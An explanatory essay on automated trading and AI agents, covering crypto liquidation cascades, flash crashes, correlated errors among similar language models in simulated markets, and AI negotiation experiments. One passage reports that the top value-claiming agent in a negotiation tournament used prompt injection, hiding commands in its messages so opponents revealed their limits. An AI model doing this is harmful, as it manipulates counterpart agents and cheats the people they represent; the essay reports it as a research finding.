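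### When the exchange does the selling

In 2010 and 2014 firms chose to withdraw, but in crypto markets software can force traders out. Many of these traders use perpetual futures, contracts on a coin's price that never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a price fall of roughly 10 per cent uses up the $1,000 deposit supporting a $10,000 position. Exchanges therefore liquidate such positions, selling them automatically as the price falls. These sales can push the price low enough to trigger the liquidation of the next trader's position.

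On 10 October 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, exchanges liquidated positions worth more than $19 billion within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the money lost.

*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) describes $2.1 billion of liquidations in 12 minutes on the Hyperliquid exchange. There were too few buyers, and the losing traders owed $304.5 million more than they had deposited. Hyperliquid covered the shortfall by auto-deleveraging, which means closing profitable traders' positions by force. This cost those traders $704.6 million, more than twice the shortfall. The paper calls this eight times too much, which does not follow from these figures. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions closed by force at $2.05 billion. This is so close to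 the $2.1 billion of liquidations that the two papers may be counting the same positions.

When an exchange closes profitable positions during a crash, it mostly transfers money between traders, but it can also add risk. For example, an investor who owns coins may have sold perpetual futures as protection against a fall in price. When the price falls, the futures make money, so the exchange may close them. The investor still owns the coins but has lost the protection in the middle of the crash.

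*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) used a log of individual trades to study how much liquidations, or forced sales, trigger further liquidations. In October 2025, each forced sale set off fewer than one further forced sale on average. A cascade like this dies out by itself, but it can still greatly enlarge the first shock. If each dollar of forced selling causes another 50 cents, the total is 2 dollars, and if it causes another 90 cents, the total is 10 dollars. The measurement covers only one crash because the log starts in May 2025, after the other six cascades in the study. According to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations, so researchers have to infer them from other data.

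### Why leaving is sensible for each firm

A flash crash can happen without any trading program malfunctioning. A market maker's software limits how much the firm may hold and how much it may lose, and a firm without these limits would soon fail. The harm occurs when one firm reaches its limits and stops trading, which can push other firms to theirs.

Suppose ten market makers buy 1,000 contracts from a seller and split them equally. If, as in Grossman and Miller's model, the burden on each firm grows with the square of its holding, each bears 100², or 10,000. If one leaves, the other nine take about 111 contracts each, and their combined burden rises from 90,000 to about 111,000. The firm that left avoids a burden of 10,000 but adds about 21,000 to the burden on the others, who will pass it on to the seller through a lower price. Each remaining firm now bears more, so it has more reason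 to leave, and nothing obliges it to stay because the E-mini market has no official market makers.

As far as anyone knows, the programs in these episodes mostly followed fixed rules. Programs that learn from data might do worse, because crashes are rare in that data. The learning programs that Gufler and colleagues simulated bought less just when sellers needed buyers. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026) reports a warning from the IMF economist Tobias Adrian that AI could lead traders to herd and set off flash crashes.

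### The cost that average spreads miss

In Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015), economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board asked whether better average liquidity might come with rare but severe strains. Average spreads can't be used to answer this, because brief strains barely change them. US shares trade for about 98,000 minutes a year. If the half-spread is 100 basis points for 20 of those minutes and 1 basis point the rest of the time, the yearly average rises by only 0.02 basis points.

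The spread also doesn't measure most of what people lose during a crash. Suppose a share worth $40 drops to a midpoint of $30 for one minute, and a saver's stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, trades at $29.90. The effective half-spread is 10 cents, but the saver has lost $10.10. In 2014 the fast firms' spreads stayed narrow even as the quantity on offer collapsed.

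One way to estimate the missing cost is to multiply the probability of a crash by the damage it does. The damage includes only real losses, such as failed hedges and trades that never happened, and not what sellers lose to buyers. In an invented example, automated market making adds 100 million dollars a year to the gains from trade, after costs, and raises the yearly chance of a crash from 4 to 10 per cent.

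| Damage from one crash | Expected extra loss per year (6% of damage) | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $12 million | +$88 million |
| $1.67 billion | $100 million | 0 |
| $5 billion | $300 million | −$200 million |

Nobody knows the true numbers well enough to say which row applies. If a market has had one such crash in 16 years, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its yearly rate runs from about 0.2 to 35 per cent. Estimating how much of that rate comes from automation is even harder.

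### Human dealers fled too

People also pull out of falling markets, as defenders of automated trading point out. On 19 October 1987 US shares fell by more than a fifth, and some dealers stopped answering their telephones. Because people react this way too, the calculation above attributes 6 percentage points of risk to automation instead of 10. But some of the selling in 1987 was also automatic, since many large investors were following portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell futures as prices fell.

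Share prices took almost two years to recover from the 1987 crash, while the E-mini took minutes in 2010. Fast programs may be part of the reason, since buyers came back within seconds of the trading pause. A quick recovery limits the damage to companies' investment plans.

After the flash crash of May 2010, Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so an investor who sold at half price was still bound by the sale. Cancelling trades also hurts people who bought when few others would, and gives them less reason to buy in the next crash. The chairman of the SEC testified that the crash had hurt those who traded during it and weakened confidence in the market.

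The timing in 2010 was also lucky. The fall began almost an hour and a half before the stock market closed. If it had begun at 3:50, mutual funds might have used false closing prices to calculate payments to customers withdrawing savings that day.

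## Do similar AI models make a market more fragile?

In a flash crash, many firms' programs reach their limits at about the same time. AI agents could also act together because many run on the same few language models. One provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of global chatbot use in September 2026, according to figures in Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026). If a million investors ask the same model about the same news, their orders may have the effect of one very large order.

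### Errors that don't average out

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's order into two parts. One responds to the gap between the price and the asset's value, so it pushes the price towards the value. The other is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to the tone of a news story. Here, "error" means this second part, although it can be a sensible response to something other than the gap.

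Suppose N agents trade, each agent's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second term doesn't contain N, so it stays the same. Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor.

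They estimated that one model's error has a variance of 0.021 and that the floor is 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. The formula then gives these results.

| Number of models | Variance of the average error | If the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

A hundred such models are therefore about as good at cancelling out one another's errors as two independent ones.

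### How alike the models are

To produce these estimates, the researchers gave each of seven models 64 invented market situations that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per situation, removed the part of its orders that the price-value gap explained, and measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

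Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Ross and colleagues measured capability with an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from people who compared chatbots' answers. Differences in capability, together with whether the two models had the same maker, explained 58 per cent of the variation in correlation using the exam and just under half using the ratings. Having the same maker made no significant difference. They also cite similar evidence from outside finance, a comparison of more than 350 language models that found about 60 per cent agreement on incorrect answers.

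The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. The 21 pairs are not independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. The paper's appendix also lists eight models but does not show which one was left out of the panel. And a weak model may answer more erratically, which lowers its correlation with every other model.

Even if correlation rises with capability, the floor may not rise. Suppose a weaker group of models has an error variance of 0.030 and a correlation of 0.3, while a stronger group has a variance of 0.015 and a correlation of 0.6. The floor, which is the variance times the correlation, is 0.009 for both. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if correlation grows faster than errors shrink.

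### The same agents with true and false news

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds to see how similar agents affect prices. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each market contained noise traders and agents that all ran the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). The agents saw a rough estimate of the asset's value. The researchers ran each set-up five times with different random seeds.

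As language models replaced more of the noise traders, the price stayed closer to the value. When all the traders were language models, the gap averaged about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet scored highest on the general tests but traded most cautiously, so it corrected the price least.

This is a fairly easy test to pass. Any program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would have beaten traders who ordered at random. The agents were also given the estimate, so they didn't have to work it out themselves.

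In a second simulation, each agent also read eight market comments every round. In one version the comments were mixed, and the language models still kept the price closer to the value than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight comments contained a false claim that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high, and advice to trade on a lower figure. When the value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at 92 to 96 and sell at a price of 100.

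With only language models in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Every order pushed the price in the right direction with the mixed comments, but with the false ones, 68 per cent of Gemini's orders did, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's.

The result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The researchers ran each set-up only three times, this time with Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the traders had the same information, whereas a real investor who had done separate research could have made a lot of money by buying an asset worth 120 for 90. The market maker kept the same spread of 0.5 per cent throughout. Because each market contained only one model, the simulations can't show whether mixing models would help, or whether prices get worse because capable models are more alike.

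### Wealth managers that sell together

Agents can also sell together without misreading anything. Kohli simulated agents that manage clients' savings in 20 large US shares, using real returns from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models, including the 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. With one dominant provider, the opinions of any number of clients' agents count as about two independent opinions. Even with a great many equal providers, they would count as only 3.5.

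Half the agents also use a volatility target. Suppose a client normally keeps 60 per cent of their savings in shares, and the agent's target for the portfolio's volatility is 12 per cent a year. The agent sells half the shares if its volatility estimate rises to 24 per cent. Three in ten agents have a loss rule, which halves a client's shareholding once the portfolio has fallen by more than 15 per cent. Each rule protects the client, but the sales push prices down and raise volatility, which can trigger the same rules for other clients.

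When the agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their own trading pushed it down by at least 1.4 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. Kohli found that this effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, depending on how much money the agents managed, as with an older kind of automated adviser that holds the same opinions but reviews each client once a month. The danger would be hard to notice in advance, because the market's yearly volatility rose only from 19.5 per cent without agents to 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market.

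Kohli then tested ways to reduce these falls.

| Change | Effect on the size of the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| More personalised opinions | 3 to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinions | Up to 12% larger |
| Spreading each sale over 5 or 10 days | 24% or 36% smaller |
| Different risk limits for different clients | 52% smaller |
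| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes heavy | 27 to 59% smaller |
| Five-day sales, different limits and a cap together | 63% smaller |

More varied opinions didn't help because opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent that dislikes one company sells its shares and buys another's, so the market as a whole hardly moves. The large falls come from agents that all cut their shareholdings at once because they watch the same volatility and the same losses. Varying the limits worked best for volatility targets, while slower selling worked best for the loss rule.

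Having several providers helps when one goes wrong. In a simulation, Kohli fed a false, pessimistic view to the clients of a single provider. The market fell by 1.05 per cent if that provider served 80 per cent of agents, but by only 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider received the false view, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 per cent however many providers there were. On the Atlanta Fed panel, Hariom Tatsat, a director at Barclays, recommended using models from several vendors. In Kohli's simulation, that advice protects against one vendor's mistakes but not against false news that everyone reads.

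The combined remedy reduced the worst falls by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 other sets of assumptions, at no measurable cost to clients. However, nobody in the simulation tries to exploit the agents. Faster traders could trade ahead of the agents' slow, predictable sales, which would make selling slowly more expensive than it is in the simulation. Kohli lists this among the model's limitations, but adds that other traders might instead buy from the agents and soften the falls.

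### Does the danger grow faster than adoption?

In Kohli's simulation, the worst falls grow more slowly than the share of the market that agents manage, because price impact in the model grows with the square root of the amount sold. The worst falls were 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market and 2.16 per cent, about three and a half times as large, when they managed 15 per cent. Kohli found no tipping point in this range.

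Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which losses feed on themselves. The first loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − r), where

r = φρβ / λ.

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, λ is price impact, and β is how strongly AI predictions affect the values they are meant to predict. Predictions might have this effect partly because firms retrain their systems on prices that the systems' own trades have moved.

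Meng and Chen estimate φ, the share of institutions using AI, at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which means AI would make losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. If λ is 0.5, losses are 13 per cent larger when 35 per cent of institutions use AI and 31 per cent larger when 70 per cent do. In the model, λ also falls as adoption grows. If it fell to 0.4, the increase in losses at 70 per cent adoption would be 42 per cent.

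That last step is hard to accept. Lower price impact means that the market absorbs orders more easily, yet in the formula it makes the market more fragile. In Kohli's model, as in most accounts of crashes, higher price impact makes a fall worse. Meng and Chen say that market depth falls with adoption, but in their equations price impact falls, so depth rises.

Meng and Chen's data cover 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 US investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. But they infer the 70 per cent from the growing similarity of managers' holdings, which could have other causes, such as more money following the same indexes. They find that returns within the group they class as AI users were about as spread out in crises as in calm periods, while the spread of other managers' returns widened by 41 per cent. This fits the idea that AI users make the same mistakes at the same time, though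 they say that quarterly data with few crises make the test a weak one. They accept that AI can improve prices when fewer firms use it, when firms' systems differ more, or when feedback is weak.

Paul Kedrosky gave the lowest estimate of the danger point when he described a model his team is still developing to the Atlanta Fed panel. The market in the model went through a series of crises once adaptive AI programs made up about 6 per cent of it, or even less. His programs adapt to the whole market in real time, which could explain why they become dangerous at a smaller share than Kohli's. He called the work experimental and did not explain how he reached the number, so it is a hypothesis for others to test.

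### Agents that don't follow the crowd

Some experiments suggest that language models herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals, who each had a private signal but could be influenced by what others did. When enough people ignore their own signal and copy others, later traders copy too, which economists call an information cascade. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own signal 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'.

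This finding doesn't contradict the risk floor, because Hansen and Lee's models each had their own signal, while agents in a real market have to work out their signals from the news. Two copies of a model that read the same report will probably reach the same conclusion, so they can place the same order even if both ignore what other traders are doing.

Models may also take their opinions from what they read. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a study called Fin-Bias found that models copied analysts' ratings when their input included them. The paper adds that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. *Ex Machina*, which simulates investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund, finds that the likelihood and severity of financial distress also depend on the type of AI.

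Thierry Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel that variety could also come from data, since two funds with the same algorithm can get different signals if they buy different data sets. One online marketplace offers investors more than 4,000 of them. He said he had not researched the effect on herding, and noted that trading programs also produce market data that other programs learn from.

Agents given different data may still trade alike if their models share a bias. Kohli cites a 2024 study in which two leading models' readings of market sentiment had a correlation of 0.78. The study also found that language models' forecasts extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. Agents that forecast this way would tend to buy after any rise, whatever data they were given.

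### What the Bank of England is simulating

The Bank of England is developing simulations with other countries' authorities to show when AI trading agents might herd, or act alike, and make a stressed market worse. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described this work to Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank is also working out scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets.

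The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project simulates a market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. BIS plans to compare them with simpler rule-based agents, which the simulations by Ross and colleagues did not do. The project will also test how the agents behave under stress and whether changes to their design make them behave less alike.

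Breeden wrote in an April 2026 letter that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, though the risk could grow quickly. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility and strain liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

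### How many others sell, and what they read

Suppose an advice platform sells shares worth 1 per cent of a day's trading because its clients have reached their risk limits. If daily volatility is 1.2 per cent, the price falls by 0.12 per cent under Kohli's square-root rule. The clients pass the risk to buyers who are more willing to bear it, so both sides gain.

If 24 other platforms of the same size sell on the same day, total sales reach 25 per cent of a day's trading and the price falls by 0.6 per cent. Every client sells at a price pushed down five times as far as if one platform had sold alone, and the larger fall may take other clients to their limits. Most of the extra cost is a transfer to the buyers, but clients who had to sell only because the other platforms did may have given up shares they would rather have kept.

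Now suppose the 25 platforms sell because they have all read the same profit warning. If the warning is true and makes the shares worth 0.6 per cent less, their sales bring the price to the right level. If it is false, their sales leave the price 0.6 per cent too low, and the sellers lose money to the buyers.

A single platform can't tell from its own order how many others are selling, but a regulator could by adding up all the platforms' orders. Using 240 simulated markets, Kohli built an index that combines the agents' total trading with market volatility and price impact. In markets held back for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in how bad later falls were, while the concentration of model providers explained none of it.

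## When agents negotiate, do they enlarge the deal or only divide it?

Unlike shares and futures, a used car or a supply contract usually has no public price, so the two sides have to find each other and agree on terms. Companies have started to use software for this. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which in 2022 began using software to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one.

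### Price and everything else

Suppose a good is worth 100 to a buyer and costs a seller 80. If they trade, they gain a total of 20 at any price. The buyer would also pay 30 more for early delivery, which would cost the seller 10.

| Deal | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 90, normal delivery | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Price 95, normal delivery | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Price 90, early delivery | 40 | 0 | 40 |
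| Price 110, early delivery | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that pushes the price from 90 to 95 moves 5 from one side to the other and creates no value. An agent that finds out about early delivery doubles the total gain. The seller won't agree to early delivery at the old price, so the price has to rise, and at 110 both sides do better than at 90. An agent that holds out for 95 and loses the sale destroys 20 of value.

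### Why good deals fail

Deals often fail because each side hides what the deal is worth to it. Suppose the seller's cost is still 80, but the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, and only the buyer knows it. The seller names one price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. At 90, three-quarters of buyers accept and the seller makes 7.5 on average. At 100, half accept and the seller makes 10. At 110, a quarter accept and the seller makes 7.5. So the seller asks 100 and loses half the buyers, although all of them value the good at more than the seller's cost.

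If the buyer knows the seller's cost, letting the buyer name the price solves this problem. The buyer offers 80, and every worthwhile sale goes ahead. But in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee this when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both secret and neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. As long as both take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them, some deals that would benefit both will fail.

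In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so half of all pairs should trade. Under the best possible procedure, a pair trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, which happens in 28 per cent of all pairs. The deals that fail are those with the smallest gains, so the total gain falls by only about 16 per cent.

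AI agents face the same problem, because an agent that revealed its client's limit would get the client a worse price. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents, unlike people, could base their behaviour on each other's source code, which makes new kinds of commitment possible. An agent might therefore prove that it is quoting its client's real instructions. But the client could still lie to the agent, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's result would still apply.

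Cheaper bargaining makes a different set of deals possible, those that would gain less than the haggling costs. If each side in the first example had to haggle for an hour and valued that hour at 12, they would spend 24 to gain 20, so they wouldn't start. If agents can haggle for 1 each, the sale goes ahead and adds 18. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents will greatly reduce such transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. They note that an agent can start in January 2026 on a rental for summer 2027, and can bargain with many sellers at once. Bargaining with many sellers also eases the problem of hidden values, because a seller competing with ten others can't ask much more than cost.

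### A tournament of prompts

Vaccaro and colleagues held a tournament to learn which instructions make an AI agent a good negotiator. The 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote a prompt, the instructions given to a language model. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so a better model could not explain anyone's success. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. In some negotiations, they haggled over the price of a chair. In others, they played a landlord and a tenant, or a recruiter and a job candidate, and had several issues to settle, so they could increase the total value of the deal by trading concessions.

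A language model scored each prompt for warmth (how friendly and understanding it told the agent to be) and dominance (how assertive and competitive). Warm agents reached more deals, and in negotiations with several issues they also created more value and earned more for themselves. They gained this advantage by avoiding breakdowns. Among completed deals, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and the deals were not significantly more valuable. Dominant agents took a larger share of the deals they closed, but those deals were worth less in total.

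An agent can earn more in total by taking less from each deal if it closes enough additional deals. Suppose each deal is worth 40. A warm agent closes 80 of 100 negotiations and keeps 18 from each deal, for a total of 1,440. A cold agent closes 60 and keeps 22, for a total of 1,320. The warm agent's partners also earn more in total, 1,760 compared with 1,080 for the cold agent's.

The prompt with the best overall results told its agent to work out its own priorities and price limits, and what the other side probably wanted, before negotiating. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed, so an agent can enlarge a deal and still take a good share of it.

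The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in messages to another agent. Its commands made opponents reveal what they would accept, and it then pressed them whenever they offered less. Its gain is a transfer from agents with weaker defences. Other agents rated their dealings with it among the worst in the competition.

These results are correlations. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The agents also bargained for points, not for goods that somebody wanted.

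Language models do not seem to enlarge deals more than people do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models and Bayesian agents (programs that use statistics to update their beliefs) in a bargaining game with several players. People and language models reached similar total gains, and the Bayesian agents gained the most.

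### When a weak agent meets a strong one

Different clients will use different models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The agents negotiated only over price, so a model could change the total value only by making or losing a sale.

The researchers measured how much a weak model costs its owner by comparing prices in the 39 sales that every pairing of models completed. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, the price ended about 6 per cent below the list price on average. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1 or 2 per cent more than that, and sellers with a weaker model received between 7 and 14 per cent less. Weak buyers may have lost less because they had only the 6 per cent discount to lose, while weak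 sellers could lose their whole margin. For example, a seller with costs of 80 who gets 90.50 instead of 100 loses nearly half its profit.

All of this is a transfer, since the same goods changed hands. But the model also affected the number of sales. OpenAI's o3 was best at bargaining over price, yet closed fewer sales than average. GPT-4.1 gave up a little more on price, closed more sales, and made the largest total profit as a seller, 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

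More deals aren't always better, either. In some tests the buyer's budget was only 80 per cent of the seller's cost, so the right outcome was no sale. If a good costs the seller 80 and is worth at most 64 to the buyer, a sale loses them at least 16 in total. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, sold below cost at a rate of almost 18.5 per cent in these tests. As a buyer, it exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases overall, while the stronger models did so in under 3 per cent.

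Some weaker buyer agents told the seller their budget when asked. The seller then quoted a price close to it, sometimes above the list price, and the buyer accepted. Buyers with larger budgets generally got smaller discounts, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price.

### Real goods and secret handicaps

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested stronger and weaker agents by having them trade things people owned. An AI model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received 100 dollars to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled without asking for approval. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over 4,000 dollars.

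The company also ran three other versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about 20 dollars. In one case, the same buyer bought the same seller's broken folding bike for 65 dollars when Opus was selling and 38 dollars when Haiku was. The buyer got the bike either way, so the 27-dollar difference was only a transfer from buyer to seller.

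People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Better agents may have enlarged the market, or they may have won deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made. The four markets had 782 deals in total, or about 196 each, and the all-Opus market had 186. One market is slim evidence, but it gives no sign that better agents produced more trade overall.

Nobody measured the joint gain directly. Participants seemed satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service, which suggests that the deals created some value. However, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

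People didn't notice when they had the worse agent. They rated Opus's deals and Haiku's deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. People who can't tell that their agent bargains badly have no reason to replace it, so competition between providers may not correct the problem.

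### The person who writes the instructions

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found almost the opposite. People wrote strategies for agents selling and buying a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for 18,000 dollars, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for 22,000, so the two sides together gained 4,000 dollars if they agreed and nothing if they didn't. Better models made little difference, but a numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

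Differences between the experiments may explain this. People in the car experiment wrote detailed strategies for one known sale and could test them as often as they liked. Participants in Project Deal gave an interview of less than ten minutes, and their agents then dealt with hundreds of different objects. Instructions probably matter more when people put more work into them.

The outcomes in the car experiment clustered at an even split and at zero. A zero can mean that the agents failed to agree, which wastes 4,000 dollars, or that one of them took the whole gain, which wastes nothing. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) also found that outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people bargaining for themselves, and that people's personality and gender helped predict how well their agents did. Using agents therefore doesn't remove differences in bargaining ability. Some people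 are better than others at instructing agents, a skill the paper calls "machine fluency".

Both experiments made people hand over full control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that such studies leave out users' choice of how much control to keep. An owner who approved each purchase would probably have stopped the second snowboard.

### If everyone buys a better bargainer

Suppose that, in the first example, either side can pay 2 for a better agent that moves the price by 5.

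| Who buys the better agent | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the seller | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Each side does better by paying, whatever the other does. When both pay, the price returns to 90 and they have lost the 4 they spent, much as in the race for faster trading connections. The estimates from Project Deal fit this pattern. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's advantage of $2.68 and the buyer's of $2.45 nearly cancel, so the predicted price rises by only 23 cents.

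The parties can also compete by making their agents stubborn. Hadfield and Koh trace to the economist Thomas Schelling the insight that a client often does better with a negotiator who is less desperate to agree than the client is. Clients can choose an AI agent's attitude, which is hard to do with a human negotiator. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could start a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

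Suppose each client in the sale worth 20 can choose a soft agent or a tough one that insists on 15. Two soft agents split the gain evenly, a tough agent gets 15 from a soft one, and two tough agents never agree. If each client chooses a tough agent half the time, without knowing the other's choice, neither can do better by changing strategy. A quarter of the sales then fail, and each client expects 7.5 instead of the 10 they would get with two soft agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, also model the design of agents as a game and show that its outcome can be bad for everyone.

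On the other hand, agents could lower transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues observe that human negotiators are expensive in contests because the best ones are scarce, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost. If agents stay cheap, a bargaining race between them might waste less than the contests between lawyers and brokers that it replaces. But if agents bargain better with more computing power, the price of using them could rise with the stakes. Firms may also respond to buyers who bargain better by making their prices harder to compare.

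The net result of these effects depends on how many new deals the agents make possible. Suppose 50 of 100 possible sales, each worth 20, happen without agents, and haggling costs each side 1. The total gain is 50 × 18, or 900. With agents, each side spends 2 on a better bargainer, so each sale adds only 16. The agents still raise the total if they bring about at least seven more sales, since 57 × 16 is 912. If all 100 sales happened, the total would be 1,600. We have no estimate from the experiments of how many sales would be new, and because the company created the whole market in Project Deal, we can't infer from it what people would have traded otherwise.

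### Finding the right partner

Agents may add the most value before the bargaining starts, by finding someone who has what the client wants. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that agents on both sides would make communication easier and give buyers and sellers more options. For example, if restaurants' websites don't mention outdoor seating, few people will phone thirty of them to ask, but an agent could contact them all.

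*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market that Microsoft has made public. Agents for 100 customers looked for particular dishes and amenities among 300 invented restaurants, each with its own agent. A meal was worth twice its usual price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing if it didn't. The researchers also ran a smaller version and one with building contractors.

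GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool showed each customer's agent the three best matches. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, but the leading companies' models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of amenities. Talking to the restaurants' agents therefore helped customers get what they wanted. However, the measure included only customers' gains, so a lower price counted as an improvement even though the restaurant lost the same amount. The new value is the part of the gain that came from better matches.

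Models also did worse when they had more choice. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of 3, customers' gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw, and some made poor choices about which to contact. These models are all more than a year old, so newer ones may handle long lists better.

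A more lasting limit is how little an agent knows about its client. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a sequel to Project Deal, staff in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to find one they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly guessed which of two books its client would prefer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The agents traded well, but the market fell short of its potential, mainly because they knew too little about people's tastes. Anthropic then reran the trading many times and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

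Small errors of this kind can outweigh the benefit of a much wider search. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for partners among an unlimited number of other copies. If enough different qualities matter, a person finds a better match by meeting just two people than through the AI search. Shahidi and colleagues make a similar point about home sales. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, which are easy to explain to an agent, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, some never put into words.

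### Floods of offers

When contacting someone takes almost no effort, people's agents may contact far too many others. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Each applicant gains a little by having AI write one more tailored letter, but the employer has to read it, and the other applicants become harder to notice.

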